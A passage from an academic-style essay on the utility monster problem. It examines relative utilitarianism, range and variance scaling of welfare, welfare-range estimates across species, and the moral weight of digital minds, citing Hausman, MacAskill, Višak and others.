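- The ranking meets a weak form of monotonicity, the idea that an option should not fall in the ranking because someone has come to favour it.
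- The ranking meets a technical form of continuity, the idea that tiny changes in preferences should not cause sudden jumps.

They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that fits.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof that shows more clearly what these conditions exclude. Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum of utilities but lets the weights depend on what people want. A planner could give almost no weight to people whose tastes she thought bad, or extra weight to people whose preferences were unusual. Börgers and Choo exclude the extra weight by requiring the trade-off between two beings to depend only on those two beings' preferences. They exclude the penalty for bad taste with a condition on redundant options, similar to Dhillon and Mertens's. A utilitarian who accepts both conditions therefore can't give the monster less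 weight for having desires she finds greedy.

These proofs compare how a rule ranks outcomes under many different patterns of preferences. Karni and Weymark show that a single pattern is enough. They keep Harsanyi's conditions and add an impartiality condition, under which two lotteries are equally good if only two beings care about the choice between them and those two have opposite preferences of equal strength.

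Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the change in a being's chance of getting its best outcome rather than its worst. Suppose switching lotteries would raise the monster's chance from 40% to 50% and lower a human's from 50% to 40%. Their condition implies that the switch makes things neither better nor worse, which is possible only if the two beings' scaled utilities have equal weight. But on the original scales the monster would gain 100 and the human would lose 1. Someone who thinks these numbers measure real quantities of welfare on a common scale would call the switch an improvement and so reject the condition.

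Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure is a moral choice and that it treats individuals as if they had the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". They add that if there were an objective measure of each person's welfare, their rule would probably not maximise its total. So relative utilitarianism does not refute the gains premise unless there is some reason to believe that all welfare ranges really are equal. Like the Nash product, it gives up the first step of Nozick's argument instead.

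### Options nobody would choose

The scaled utility of an option depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose we add an option, D, that gives the monster 10,000 and the humans nothing. The monster's scaled utility in A falls from 1 to 0.1, although the takeover would be just as pleasant for it as before. With ten humans, C still comes first, but in other cases adding an option changes which one comes first.

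The compromise was best in the case with one human, but this changes if torturing the monster becomes an option. Torture would lower the monster's utility to −9,000 and give the human nothing. The monster's range grows from 1,000 to 10,000, and the scaled sums for A, B and C become 1, 1.74 and 1.9, so exclusion (C) is now best. The monster loses its share of the cake because of an added option that would benefit nobody.

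Adding an option that would harm the humans has the opposite effect. Suppose ten humans and the monster could also choose F, a disaster that gives the monster 0 and each human −990.

| Option | Monster | Each human | Scaled sum without F | Scaled sum with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 10.9 |
| B | 400 | 8 | 8.4 | 10.38 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 0 | −990 | n/a | 0 |

The takeover is now best. Each human's range has grown from 10 to 1,000, so her share of the cake is worth only a hundredth of that range. Ten such shares add up to 0.1, while the takeover is worth 1 to the monster.

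Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called relative utilitarianism "extremely unsatisfactory" because options of this kind can affect it. They propose measuring each being's range only over the Pareto frontier, which excludes any option that is worse for someone and better for nobody than some other option. This excludes both the torture of the monster and F from the calculation.

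Frontier scaling does not fully protect the humans, however. Suppose the disaster would give the monster 1,001 instead of 0, only slightly more than the takeover would. The disaster is then the monster's favourite option, so it belongs to the frontier, and each human's range is 1,000 again. The takeover scores about 10.9, the compromise about 10.4 and exclusion 10, so the monster gets the cake.

A relative utilitarian could reply that the other options on a list should sometimes matter. Peitler and Schlag use an example of Sen's, in which someone politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were another. The second apple changes what taking the first one means, because the first is no longer the last. The possibility of a disaster, however, doesn't change what happens to anyone in A, B or C.

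### Narrow and broad scaling

Narrow scaling uses only the options now available, while broad scaling uses all the options that might arise. Peitler and Schlag show that each gives up a different assumption of Arrow's. Narrow scaling lets the ranking of two options change when the menu changes. Broad scaling keeps that ranking fixed, but it takes account of preferences about unavailable options, which Arrow ruled out.

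With only two options, narrow scaling amounts to a majority vote. Each being's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, however much the being cares. If a doctor can treat either Bob's severed artery or Jeff's papercut, the two options tie, as they did under the Nash product with no treatment as the baseline.

Majority votes can also produce cycles. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill and colleagues prove that every narrow statistical method can produce them too. Their proof concerns competing moral theories, but it also applies to beings. Suppose a monster and two humans have the following utilities for options P, Q and R.

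| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monster | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ann | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 0 |

When only two options are available, Q beats P because the monster and Ben prefer it, R beats Q because the monster and Ann prefer it, and P beats R because both humans prefer it. An official who always followed the rule could move from P to Q, from Q to R and from R back to P. If each move wasted a little of everyone's welfare, all three beings would end up worse off than when they started.

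MacAskill and colleagues treat the cycles as a reason to reject narrow scaling, though not necessarily a decisive one. They give more weight to another problem, which is that under narrow scaling one decision can't matter more to a person than another decision does. Under broad scaling, a severed artery can take up much of Bob's range while a papercut takes up almost none of Jeff's, so the doctor should treat Bob.

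Broad scaling requires a decision about which options to include. Peitler and Schlag include whatever is possible in a given setting, such as all the prices a seller might charge. In one of their examples, a seller charges students $20 and adults $35, and a policymaker could require a single price, which would be $30. The single price would reduce the students' total benefit from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, so the adults would gain more money than the students would lose. Peitler and Schlag divide each group's benefit by what it would be if the product were free, the best possible price for both groups. The students' score then falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, and the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. By these scores, separate prices are better if the groups are the same size, and the single price is better if fewer than about 29% of the customers are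 students.

Unlike a list of prices, a list of everything that might happen to someone has no natural limits. MacAskill and colleagues suggest averaging a person's range over all the sets of options that person might face, weighting each set by how likely it was before any evidence came in. A remote possibility of disaster then adds little to a human's range. They concede that people would often have very little idea where an option falls on this scale, but they accept this because they are looking for a standard of what is right, which need not be easy to apply.

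### The single-minded monster

On broad scaling, the list includes many disasters like F. A human's range runs from the worst agony she might suffer to the best life she might have, and her share of the cake is a tiny part of it. If her range is 10,000 units, a gain of 10 units from cake is worth 0.001 on the common scale, and the ten humans' shares are worth 0.01 in total.

Whether the humans' combined gain of 100 units outweighs the monster's gain of 1,000 depends on what else the monster cares about. If its range is a million units, the cake is worth only 0.001 to it after scaling, the same as to each human, and the humans together have the stronger claim. But if the monster cares only about cake, its range is 1,000 units and the cake is worth 1. One monster unit then counts for 10 human units instead of 1, so scaling strengthens the monster's claim by raising its gain from 10 times the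 humans' combined gain to 100 times.

Even a being with only mild pleasures can benefit in this way. Suppose a being cares about only two things, cake and a certain song, and gets a mild pleasure from each. The cake is worth 0.5 of the being's range. If each human would lose 0.001 of her range by giving up the cake, it would take more than 500 humans to outweigh this being. Shulman and Bostrom's digital mind that wants only for someone to press a red button has an even stronger claim. One press is worth its whole range, so it would take more than 1,000 humans to outweigh it.

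Nozick's monster is dangerous because its welfare has such a wide range, which the zero-one rule narrows. The single-minded being's welfare may have a very small range, and the rule expands it to match everyone else's.

MacAskill and colleagues found the same problem with moral theories. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and almost nothing else matters. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, and they calculate that she should do so even if her confidence in the second theory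 were only 0.000001%.

One response is to compare beings by something closer to everyday life than their best and worst outcomes. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, objected that zero-one scaling lets extremely far-fetched possibilities determine what people do, and suggested that a dollar should count the same for every theory. Applied to beings, this rule would turn someone who barely wanted money into a monster. To make a dollar count as much for them as for anyone else, we would have to stretch their whole scale, so everything else they wanted would count for far more. The commenter saw a similar difficulty and suggested using a broad basket of resources instead of money.

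### Scaling by spread

The distance between best and worst is only one way to measure how widely a being's utilities vary. The zero-one rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Sen thought this no fairer than setting the worst to 0 and making the person's utilities from all options sum to 1. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Hausman is therefore wrong to claim that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences.

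They also reject Sen's alternative, because it treats two beings differently when their utilities are mirror images of each other. Suppose there are 100 options. One being finds 99 of them equally good and the last one terrible, so each good option is worth 1/99. Another finds 99 equally bad and the last one wonderful, so the wonderful option is worth 1. The second being's range is therefore 99 times as large as the first's.

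MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance scaling, which gives every being's utilities the same standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. One of their arguments treats a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. A theory that values all the options equally lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal, and it has no influence on any choice. The further a theory lies from this line, the more influence it has. If distance is measured in the ordinary way, theories equally far from the line have the same standard deviation. If distance is instead the largest difference in any coordinate, they have the same range, as under the zero-one rule.

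Their other argument starts from voting power. They consider how much a tiny increase in a theory's weight would improve decisions by that theory's own standards, and prove that, under certain assumptions, only variance scaling makes this improvement the same for every theory. If they instead count only how often the extra weight would change a decision, a similar argument supports equalising the average difference between two options.

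Variance scaling gives some single-minded beings a shorter scale. If someone presses the red button in half of all the options, the standard deviation of the digital mind's utilities is half its range, so its scaled range is 2. Suppose a human's best and worst outcomes are rare, so that her scaled range is 20. Losing 0.001 of that range then counts for 0.02, and a press of the button outweighs such losses to up to 100 humans, instead of 1,000 under range scaling.

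But a being that wants something rare does better than under the zero-one rule. Suppose there are 10,000 equally weighted options. One being likes a single option and is indifferent between the rest, while another likes half of them equally and is indifferent between the others. The table shows the length of each being's range after scaling.

| What every being has in common | Range of the being that likes one option | Range of the being that likes half | First range divided by second |
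|---|---|---|---|
| Range (zero-one rule) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | About 100 | 2 | About 50 |
| Average difference between two options | About 5,000 | 2 | About 2,500 |
| Average distance from the median | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

Under variance scaling, the first being can outweigh about 50 beings of the second kind when its one option is available. If the button is pressed in only one option in 10,000, the digital mind can outweigh up to about 5,000 humans, five times as many as under the zero-one rule.

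A defender of variance scaling could say that this is fair because the first being influences only choices that involve its option, while the others have some influence on many choices. That may be a reasonable way to divide influence between the moral theories one person is weighing, but it is less reassuring to the people who lose to the monster on the one occasion when it cares about the result.

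Methods that depend on the spread of utilities are also sensitive to how we count the options. Suppose the options are cake for the monster, a song for a human, or neither, and each being cares only about its own treat. Variance scaling then gives both the same range. But if the song comes in two recordings that nobody can tell apart, and we count them as separate options, the monster's scaled range becomes about 15% longer than the human's. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats this kind of sensitivity as a serious worry about variance scaling, and points out that duplicates don't affect the zero-one rule, because the best and worst outcomes stay the same. Weighting the options by probability would avoid the problem in this example, as long as the two recordings split the original song's probability between them.

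### Copies and small appetites

The zero-one rule limits how much each being can count for, but not how many beings there are. If eleven copies of the monster could all fully enjoy the takeover, for example because it gave them a virtual world to share, A would score 11 and C would score 10.

Copying helps the monster under the Nash product, but it wouldn't help under scaling if the copies had to divide a cake and each copy's utility were proportional to its share. Their scores would add up to 1 however many there were. Minds that want very little are a greater threat. Suppose a designer creates 1,000 digital minds that each want one crumb and nothing else, and the cake contains 1,000 crumbs. Giving them the cake would produce a total score of 1,000, while ten humans can never score more than 10 together. Each crumb might bring very little pleasure, so a utilitarian who added up unscaled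 welfare could well favour the humans.

A theorist might try to give copies less weight. Börgers and Choo note that without the continuity condition, Dhillon and Mertens's other conditions would allow a being's weight to depend on how many others have the same preferences. A thousand identical minds might then count for no more than one. But a designer could avoid the discount by making each mind's preferences slightly different, and the discount would also reduce the influence of humans who happened to agree. It wouldn't apply to the crumb-eaters anyway, because each wants a crumb for itself, so no two rank the outcomes the same way.

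## Is there reason to believe that every being's welfare range is equal?

The crumb-eaters can outweigh the humans because the zero-one rule treats each crumb-eater's welfare range as equal to a human's. A theorist might treat all welfare ranges as equal for three reasons. She may believe that they are equal, meaning that the distance between the worst and the best welfare a being can have is the same for everyone. She may think it fair to give every being the same influence, whatever its range. Or she may need a common scale, have no evidence for a better one, and adopt this one as a convention.

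Only the factual claim could refute the monster. If all ranges are equal, the monster can never gain more than one human range in total. Suppose that a takeover would cost each of ten humans half of her range. They would lose five ranges between them, so the gains premise would be false, and a utilitarian could oppose the takeover while still holding that the right act produces the greatest total welfare. (The monster could still outweigh a single human, if the cake covered more of its range than of hers.)

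If equal scaling is a rule of fairness or a convention, the humans' combined losses can count for more than the monster's gain, but the monster may still gain more welfare than they lose.

### Preferences at the top and the bottom

Hausman thought that the preference theory of welfare leads to the zero-one rule without any appeal to fairness. Economists often say utility merely represents preference, and he took this literally. On this reading, a person's utility records where the actual outcome lies in their preference ranking, not how much they have of anything.

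Suppose that Ira and Jill have each ended up with the outcome they like least. Each would prefer any other outcome, so none of their preferences are satisfied. Jill could be worse off than Ira only if something besides the satisfaction of preferences counted, and on this theory nothing else does. So Ira and Jill are equally badly off. By the same reasoning, they are equally well off if each has the outcome they like most.

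Once both ends of the two scales match, preferences over gambles determine the points in between, as they did for the monster's snack. Without gambles, the method would compare only the top, the bottom and an undivided middle. Greaves and Lederman describe an alternative that counts places in each ranking, so that the tenth outcome from the bottom of Ira's ranking is as good for him as the tenth from the bottom of Jill's is for her. Hausman objected that such counts depend on an arbitrary division of outcomes. "Rain tomorrow" could be one outcome or a hundred, one for each possible amount of rain.

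Gambles don't help either unless utility has an upper and a lower limit. If each further cake raises the monster's utility by 1,000, however many it has already had, the monster has no best outcome to set to 1. Hausman accepted that nobody could then compare its satisfaction with a human's. For a monster with an unlimited appetite, his argument therefore leaves the gains premise neither true nor false, and doesn't show that the monster gains no more than anyone else.

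He also argued from a change of preferences. Suppose that Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their preference rankings, and a critic claims that Jill is worse off than Ira. Jill's preferences then change to match Ira's, and she is at the bottom of her new ranking too. She is no better off than before, since none of her preferences was satisfied before or after the change. But she now has the same preferences and place in the ranking as Ira, so she must be as well off as he is. The critic therefore has to say both that her welfare rose and that it stayed the same.

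The critic can answer that Jill's welfare did rise. The claim that it stayed the same assumes that being at the bottom of one ranking is as bad as being at the bottom of another, which is what Hausman was trying to prove. Comparing Jill before and after the change raises the same difficulty as comparing her with Ira.

Weintraub rejects Hausman's arguments for the rule, and Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, argues against an assumption close to Hausman's. On the standard view, someone's preferences are satisfied to the degree that they prefer the actual outcome to the alternatives. Rossi argues that this conflicts with a basic intuition about satisfaction.

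A full pint glass holds more water than a full thimble, though both are equally full. Hausman would reply that, on the preference theory, welfare is like fullness, and nothing corresponds to the amount of water. That is right if welfare is the proportion of a being's desires that are satisfied. But a theorist could instead hold that satisfying a stronger desire adds more to welfare. If the strength of desires can be compared between beings, a monster with stronger desires could be better off at the top of its ranking than a human is at the top of hers.

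Treating everyone as equally well off in their favourite option also conflicts with the importance people place on feelings. Sevilla imagines two people who both have the option they would choose above all others, although one is depressed and the other is happy. The zero-one rule counts them as equally well off. A defender who relies only on people's choices can't reply that nobody would be depressed in their favourite option, since choices alone don't reveal how anyone feels.

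Hausman himself noticed that the rule counts people as worse off when they imagine a new kind of bliss. He measured satisfaction against everything a person has conceived of, not only the options open to them, so imagining the bliss raises the top of their ranking and leaves their present life further below it. He counted this result, along with counterexamples from Hammond, Sen, Rawls and Griffin, against the preference theory.

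### The most intense pleasure

Hedonists can't use Hausman's argument, because they think pleasure is an amount of something. They would need another reason to think that the monster's best pleasure is no more intense than a human's.

David Mathers suggests a reason to believe that every being's welfare range is equal in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a blog post about Shulman and Bostrom's paper. Philosophers find it hard to explain what makes one being's pleasure more intense than another's. Mathers thinks one of the best explanations implies that every mind capable of pleasure and pain has the same maximum intensity of each. He therefore doubts that a digital mind could feel pleasures more intense than any human's.

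Some definitions of intensity would support a shared maximum. In a comment on the post, Michael St. Jules describes the Welfare Footprint Project's definitions, which grade pain by its effects. Disabling pain constantly holds an animal's attention, and excruciating pain drives it to risky or seemingly irrational behaviour. St. Jules is unsure whether anything beyond this point could be used to compare minds. If a pain's intensity is its control over attention and behaviour, a pain with complete control can't become more intense. But a hedonist who thinks intensity depends on how a pain feels can say that two pains might control two beings completely while one feels far worse.

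St. Jules also considers two brains that are alike except that one has fewer pain-causing neurons, or less sensitive ones. He thinks the same signals would probably cause less pain in that brain. This doesn't settle whether the two brains have the same maximum pain, since a brain with less sensitive neurons might reach the same peak after a worse injury. That seems less plausible for a brain with fewer of these neurons.

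His main objection concerns how each being trades pleasure against pain. Suppose that Ira's worst pain is 20 times as intense as his best pleasure, and that Jill's is 40 times as intense as hers. If their worst pains are equal, Ira's best pleasure is twice as intense as Jill's, and if their best pleasures are equal, Jill's worst pain is twice as intense as Ira's. Their best pleasures and worst pains therefore can't both be equal. The table adds a monster whose worst pain is as intense as its best pleasure. Feeling nothing has a value of 0 for everyone.

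| | Worst pain divided by best pleasure | Best pleasure if all worst pains are −1 | Best pleasure if all ranges are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ira | 20 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Jill | 40 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Monster | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Even if all ranges are equal, the monster's best pleasure is more than ten times as intense as Ira's, because so little of its range is suffering. Ten people like Ira would gain 0.48 in total if each went from feeling nothing to their best pleasure, while the monster could gain 0.5.

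Mathers replied that such differences "probably sink the naive normalization strategy" he had suggested. The zero-one rule can still give everyone a scale of the same length, since it matches only the two ends. But feeling nothing would then score about 0.95 for Ira and 0.5 for the monster. If those scores measured welfare, an unconscious Ira would be much better off than an unconscious monster, which no hedonist could accept.

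### Happy mice and happy humans

Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, defends equality without relying on a particular theory of welfare. On what she calls the equality view, all beings that have welfare have fundamentally equal capacities for it, even though their cognitive and emotional abilities differ, so a happy mouse could be as well off as a happy human. She opposes the difference view, held by Shelly Kagan among others, on which a person can have a much better life than a dog, and a dog a much better life than a mouse. Like Kagan, *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* argues that, on many plausible theories, cognitive, emotional, social and neurological differences affect how much welfare an animal can have.

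One of Višak's arguments draws on animal welfare science. In 2006 Mark Bracke scored husbandry systems from 1 to 4 on how well they met animals' needs, such as food, water and rest. Dairy cows at pasture averaged 3.19 and hens in battery cages 2.16, and he concluded that the cows were better off. His conclusion follows only if a cow whose needs are all met is about as well off as a hen whose needs are all met. But Bracke's scores are not evidence for that assumption, because they measure how close each animal comes to having what it needs. Višak acknowledges that welfare scientists take no explicit position on whether capacities for welfare are equal.

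Višak also questions why extra abilities should make a better life possible. Kagan holds an objective-list theory and counts friendship and achievement among the goods that most animals can't have, or can have only to a small degree. Višak asks why an animal of a solitary species should be worse off for having no friends. On some other theories, such as the view that welfare is self-fulfilment, an animal that fulfils itself completely has as much welfare as any being can have. A utilitarian who accepted such a theory could say that a utility monster with all its needs met would be no better off than a human with all of hers.

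Višak's third argument is evolutionary. In *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of the book, Faria (2024) explains that Višak regards the capacity for pleasure as an adaptation that helps animals choose beneficial actions. A mouse has to choose between its options just as a human does, and pleasure has the same function in both, so Višak thinks they probably have the same capacity for it.

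Jevons's argument weakens this inference. A mouse that felt everything a thousand times as strongly would make the same choices as an ordinary mouse, so natural selection would not favour either, unless stronger feelings used more energy or had some other side effect. The shared function explains why a mouse prefers cheese to an electric shock, but not why its pleasure should be as intense as a human's. The inference also doesn't apply to a monster that somebody designed.

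Faria raises a related objection, that differences in physiology and neural architecture make equal intensity unlikely, and notes that pain sensitivity varies even among humans. In the research she cites, some aspects of cognitive complexity seem to increase the intensity of feelings and others to reduce it, while emotional complexity seems to widen the range. Višak claims only that the equality view is at least as plausible as its rival.

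Her view also allows for a monster that lives for a very long time. She holds that a longer life has a greater capacity for welfare, so a cat with the same positive welfare as a human at every moment is worse off over its life. By the same reasoning, a monster that lived for 8,000 years could gain a hundred times as much welfare over its life as a human who lived for 80.

### Estimates of unequal ranges

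Some researchers have tried to estimate welfare ranges instead of assuming that they are equal. The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran a project on this from May 2021 to February 2023. Fischer's *New Open Access Book* describes how the project became the book *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), which he edited.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities first reviewed the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species, as *The Welfare Range Table* reports. They then estimated how intense each species' pleasures and pains could be, relative to a human's. To turn these estimates into welfare ranges, their *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes hedonism and "valence symmetry", the view that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity affect welfare equally.

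*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives welfare ranges for the same species, with a human's range as 1, and reduces them to allow for the chance that an animal feels nothing.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.512 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.327 | 0.856 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.238 | 1.527 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.087 | 0.59 |
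| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.449 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.029 | 1.095 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.001 | 0.068 |

The medians are far from equal, but part of the difference comes from doubt about whether the animals are sentient. A shrimp that feels pain would have a wider range than the median of 0.029. Assuming hedonism and sentience, the researchers are 70% confident that none of the vertebrates they studied (pigs, chickens, carp and salmon) has a range more than twice as wide as another's. Treating these animals' ranges as equal might not be a bad approximation.

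The evidence for these estimates is thin in places. Rethink Priorities found that scientists rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait. Many of the least studied traits are emotional ones, which presumably matter most to how intensely an animal can feel. The estimates also assume that the intensity of feelings can be compared between species. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether a hen's pain is worse than a human's will think there is no range to estimate.

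If one accepts the method, the results count against exact equality but give little support to the utility monster objection. To block a takeover, a utilitarian needs only a limit on how much the monster can gain, and that limit can exceed one human range. The highest figure in the table is about 1.5, for octopuses. A being with that range could not outweigh ten humans who would each lose half of theirs. But a study of farmed animals can't establish a limit for beings unlike any of them.

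### Equal say

A theorist who thinks that ranges differ, or that nobody can know whether they do, might still scale them equally out of fairness. MacAskill and colleagues use the principle of "equal say", which gives every individual or moral theory the same influence over decisions. They think variance scaling fits this principle best, but others could choose a different statistic, because there are several ways to have an equal say.

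Suppose an official has to make four yes-or-no decisions. The monster cares about only one of them. Each of three humans cares equally about all four, and all three want the opposite of what the monster wants on its issue. The official gives equal weight to each of the 16 possible combinations of decisions.

- **Equal ranges:** Each human's range covers four issues and the monster's covers one, so each issue counts a quarter as much for a human as the one issue does for the monster. The monster wins by 1 to 0.75.
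- **Equal standard deviations:** Each issue counts half as much for a human as the one issue does for the monster. The humans win by 1.5 to 1.
- **Separate scaling of each decision:** Everyone who cares about an issue has one vote on it. The humans win by 3 to 1.

Equal ranges give every being the same amount at stake in the four decisions together, while separate scaling gives every being the same power over each decision it cares about. Equal standard deviations fall between the two, and under MacAskill and colleagues' assumptions, a little extra weight would then benefit each being equally by its own standards. All three are reasonable interpretations of fairness, so a commitment to fairness doesn't by itself lead to the zero-one rule. It also doesn't show that the humans gain more by winning than the monster would have gained.

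### A scale for want of a better one

St. Jules offers a more modest reason for equal scaling. He thinks some interpersonal comparisons are probably possible. But if none were, he argues, anyone who wanted to judge trade-offs between beings would still have to adopt some scale, and might as well divide each being's welfare by the distance between its highest and lowest levels.

He also suggests two alternatives. One equalises the distance from feeling nothing to the best pleasure, and the other equalises the distance from feeling nothing to the worst pain. Suppose again that we could raise either ten people like Ira or the monster from feeling nothing to their best pleasure. If we equalise best pleasures, the humans' combined gain outweighs the monster's by 10 to 1. If we equalise worst pains, the monster's gain outweighs theirs by 2 to 1. St. Jules would treat this conflict like uncertainty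 between moral theories, by deciding how much weight to give each scale. Choosing a scale because it favours the humans would be circular, since the scale is supposed to support that verdict.

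## What does equal scaling imply for simple minds and for ordinary people?

Equal scaling shortens the utility monster's scale, but it also lengthens the scale of any being whose welfare varies less than a human's, however simple the being. It also changes how much people count relative to one another.

### Thermostats and bacteria

Shulman and Bostrom object that methods of this kind ignore how complex or capable a mind is, so a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a human. On one view, a system has preferences if they help to explain its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything, so even a thermostat could have them. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5°C prefers the room to be at that temperature. He would give such a preference some weight, but so little that he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than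 let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds.

The zero-one rule reverses his verdict. If a thermostat has only two outcomes, the right temperature and the wrong one, thwarting it lowers its score from 1 to 0. Thwarting ten million thermostats therefore lowers the total by 10 million, while half a minute of shivering lowers the mouse's score by a tiny fraction of 1.

Suppose a town has 100,000 people and a million minimal minds, each of which wants only to stay switched on. During a power shortage, the town can supply either the people or the minds. Under equal scaling, even if every person fell from the best life she could have to the worst, the people would lose only 100,000 units in total, while the minds would lose a million if switched off. If each person lost a hundredth of her range, which is still a serious loss, 1,001 minimal minds would be enough to outweigh all the people.

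Variance scaling does little better. In the earlier example, the scaled range is 2 for each minimal mind and 20 for each person. The two sides therefore tie at 2 million when the people lose everything, and the minds win when the people lose any less.

In an online discussion of Hausman's paper, Vasco Grilo objects that equal scaling would make a bacterium's rise from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. David Mathers replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences in a morally relevant sense. The same condition applies to insects, though more people would probably think that insects meet it. Mathers accepts that equal scaling, combined with strict preference utilitarianism, probably gives animals and humans the same weight, but he suggests that the problem may be utilitarianism. This suggestion doesn't help someone who adopted equal scaling to defend utilitarianism.

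A defender might argue for equal weights by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming any being. Tomasik points out that this already assumes equal weights, since the chance of becoming each being could just as well depend on the size of its brain.

### The sixty-third cookie

A utilitarian can dismiss the thermostat by denying that it has a mind, but another of Tomasik's examples is harder to dismiss. He imagines an agent whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. If it prefers 63, the extra cookie takes it from the bottom of its scale to the top. He compares it with someone who will either have a fulfilling life or suffer days of torture and then die. Those outcomes are also the top and bottom of a scale of the same length. So under the zero-one rule, giving two such cookie-eaters an extra cookie each would be better than saving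 one person from torture and death.

Someone might reply that the cookie-eater must also care about outcomes that can't happen to it, such as having no cookies. Hausman's version of the rule does include everything a being has conceived of. If the cookie-eater could conceive of eating none, and every cookie was worth the same to it, the extra cookie would be worth only 1/63 of the cookie-eater's range, so it would take more than 63 cookie-eaters to outweigh the person. But the cookie's weight would then depend on what the cookie-eater could imagine, even if imagining it didn't change how much it enjoyed the cookie.

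Tomasik regards equal scaling as "methodologically cleaner", but he would weight preferences by the intensity of the feelings involved. Weighting by intensity agrees with the ordinary judgement about torture. However, it requires comparing intensities between beings, and a utility monster with intense enough feelings would regain its claim.

### Modest and extravagant desires

Imagination affects the scores of ordinary people too. Suppose twins lead identical lives worth 60, on a scale where the worst life either has imagined is 0 and the best is 100. Both score 0.6. If one twin then imagines a blissful life worth 200, her score falls to 0.3, although nothing else about her life has changed. If she had instead imagined a life of torment worth −100, her score would have risen to 0.8. Hausman conceded that his rule has both effects. In each case, the range between the worst and best lives she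 has imagined doubles, so a medicine that would help both twins equally counts half as much when given to her as when given to her twin.

The rule also gives more to people who want more. Hausman discusses an objection from the economist Peter Hammond, who considered bringing everyone to 90% of their maximum utility. Suppose that a modest person needs £20,000 a year to have all she wants, that a greedy person needs £1 million, and that utility is proportional to income up to those points. Bringing both to 90% would mean giving the modest person £18,000 a year and the greedy person £900,000.

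Relative utilitarianism favours the modest person instead, because it maximises the sum of the scores. Another £1,000 raises her score by 0.05 and his by only 0.001, so she gets the money until she has everything she wants. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that the rule assumes people have similar capacities for satisfaction, and that a society could then produce great social utility by teaching people simple, easily satisfied desires. If the greedy person has £20,000, persuading him to want no more would raise his score as much as giving him another £980,000.

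Sen doubted that the rule was fair or plausible, and wanted to allow for people with less capacity for satisfaction. Someone who takes little satisfaction in anything still scores 1 in her favourite outcome, so her score doesn't reflect her disadvantage. The philosopher James Griffin called the rule "just false", because people do not all reach the same peaks and valleys.

Hausman replies that these objections refute the preference theory of welfare, not the rule. He says that Griffin brings in something besides the satisfaction of preferences when he talks of higher peaks. He thinks Rawls's phrase "easily satisfied" likewise suggests a concern with people's states of mind. He agrees with Hammond that it is unfair to give the greedy person so much more, but blames the preference theory for the unfairness.

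He answers an analogy with thermometers in the same way. Imagine chemists who mark each liquid's freezing point as 0 and its boiling point as 1. At 20°C, water is at 0.2 on its scale and ethanol at about 0.7, so the chemists say that the ethanol is hotter, although the two liquids are at the same temperature. Hausman says that the chemists are right if "hotter" means closer to boiling, but that they need a better concept of heat.

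His reply does not help a utilitarian who wants to show that the monster gains no more welfare than a human. If the modest person is not better off than the greedy one, scaled scores do not measure welfare, and a monster with a score of 1 may have far more welfare than a human with the same score.

Treating the rule as a fair procedure answers Griffin's objection, because the fairness of a procedure need not depend on everyone's peaks being equally high. Hammond's objection remains, since it was about fairness, and so does the incentive to teach people to want less.

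A theorist could count only rational preferences. Hausman allows that extravagant and extremely modest desires may both be irrational, in which case the rule would not automatically favour teaching people to want very little. He still finds the rule ethically implausible. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. This restriction might also exclude the preference of a mind that only wants someone to press a red button, but wanting a sixty-third cookie is not obviously unreasonable.

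### Cautious people

Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021) notes that advocates of the zero-one rule often defend it as fair, without claiming that everyone enjoys their best option equally. The paper cites a doubt that Luce and Raiffa raised about small gambles. If the most a rich person and a poor person can win is $1, it is not clearly fair to treat that dollar as equally important to both.

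Their own criticism concerns risk aversion, which is a preference for a guaranteed amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. Suppose three people can each have an income of anywhere from £0 to £100 a day. Omar's utility is proportional to his income, Petra's to the square root of hers, and Quinn's to the fourth root of his. Each now has £20 a day.

| | Certain income as good as an even chance of £100 or £0 | Scaled utility at £20 | Gain in scaled utility from another £1 |
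|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | £50 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| Petra | £25 | 0.45 | 0.0110 |
| Quinn | £6.25 | 0.67 | 0.0082 |

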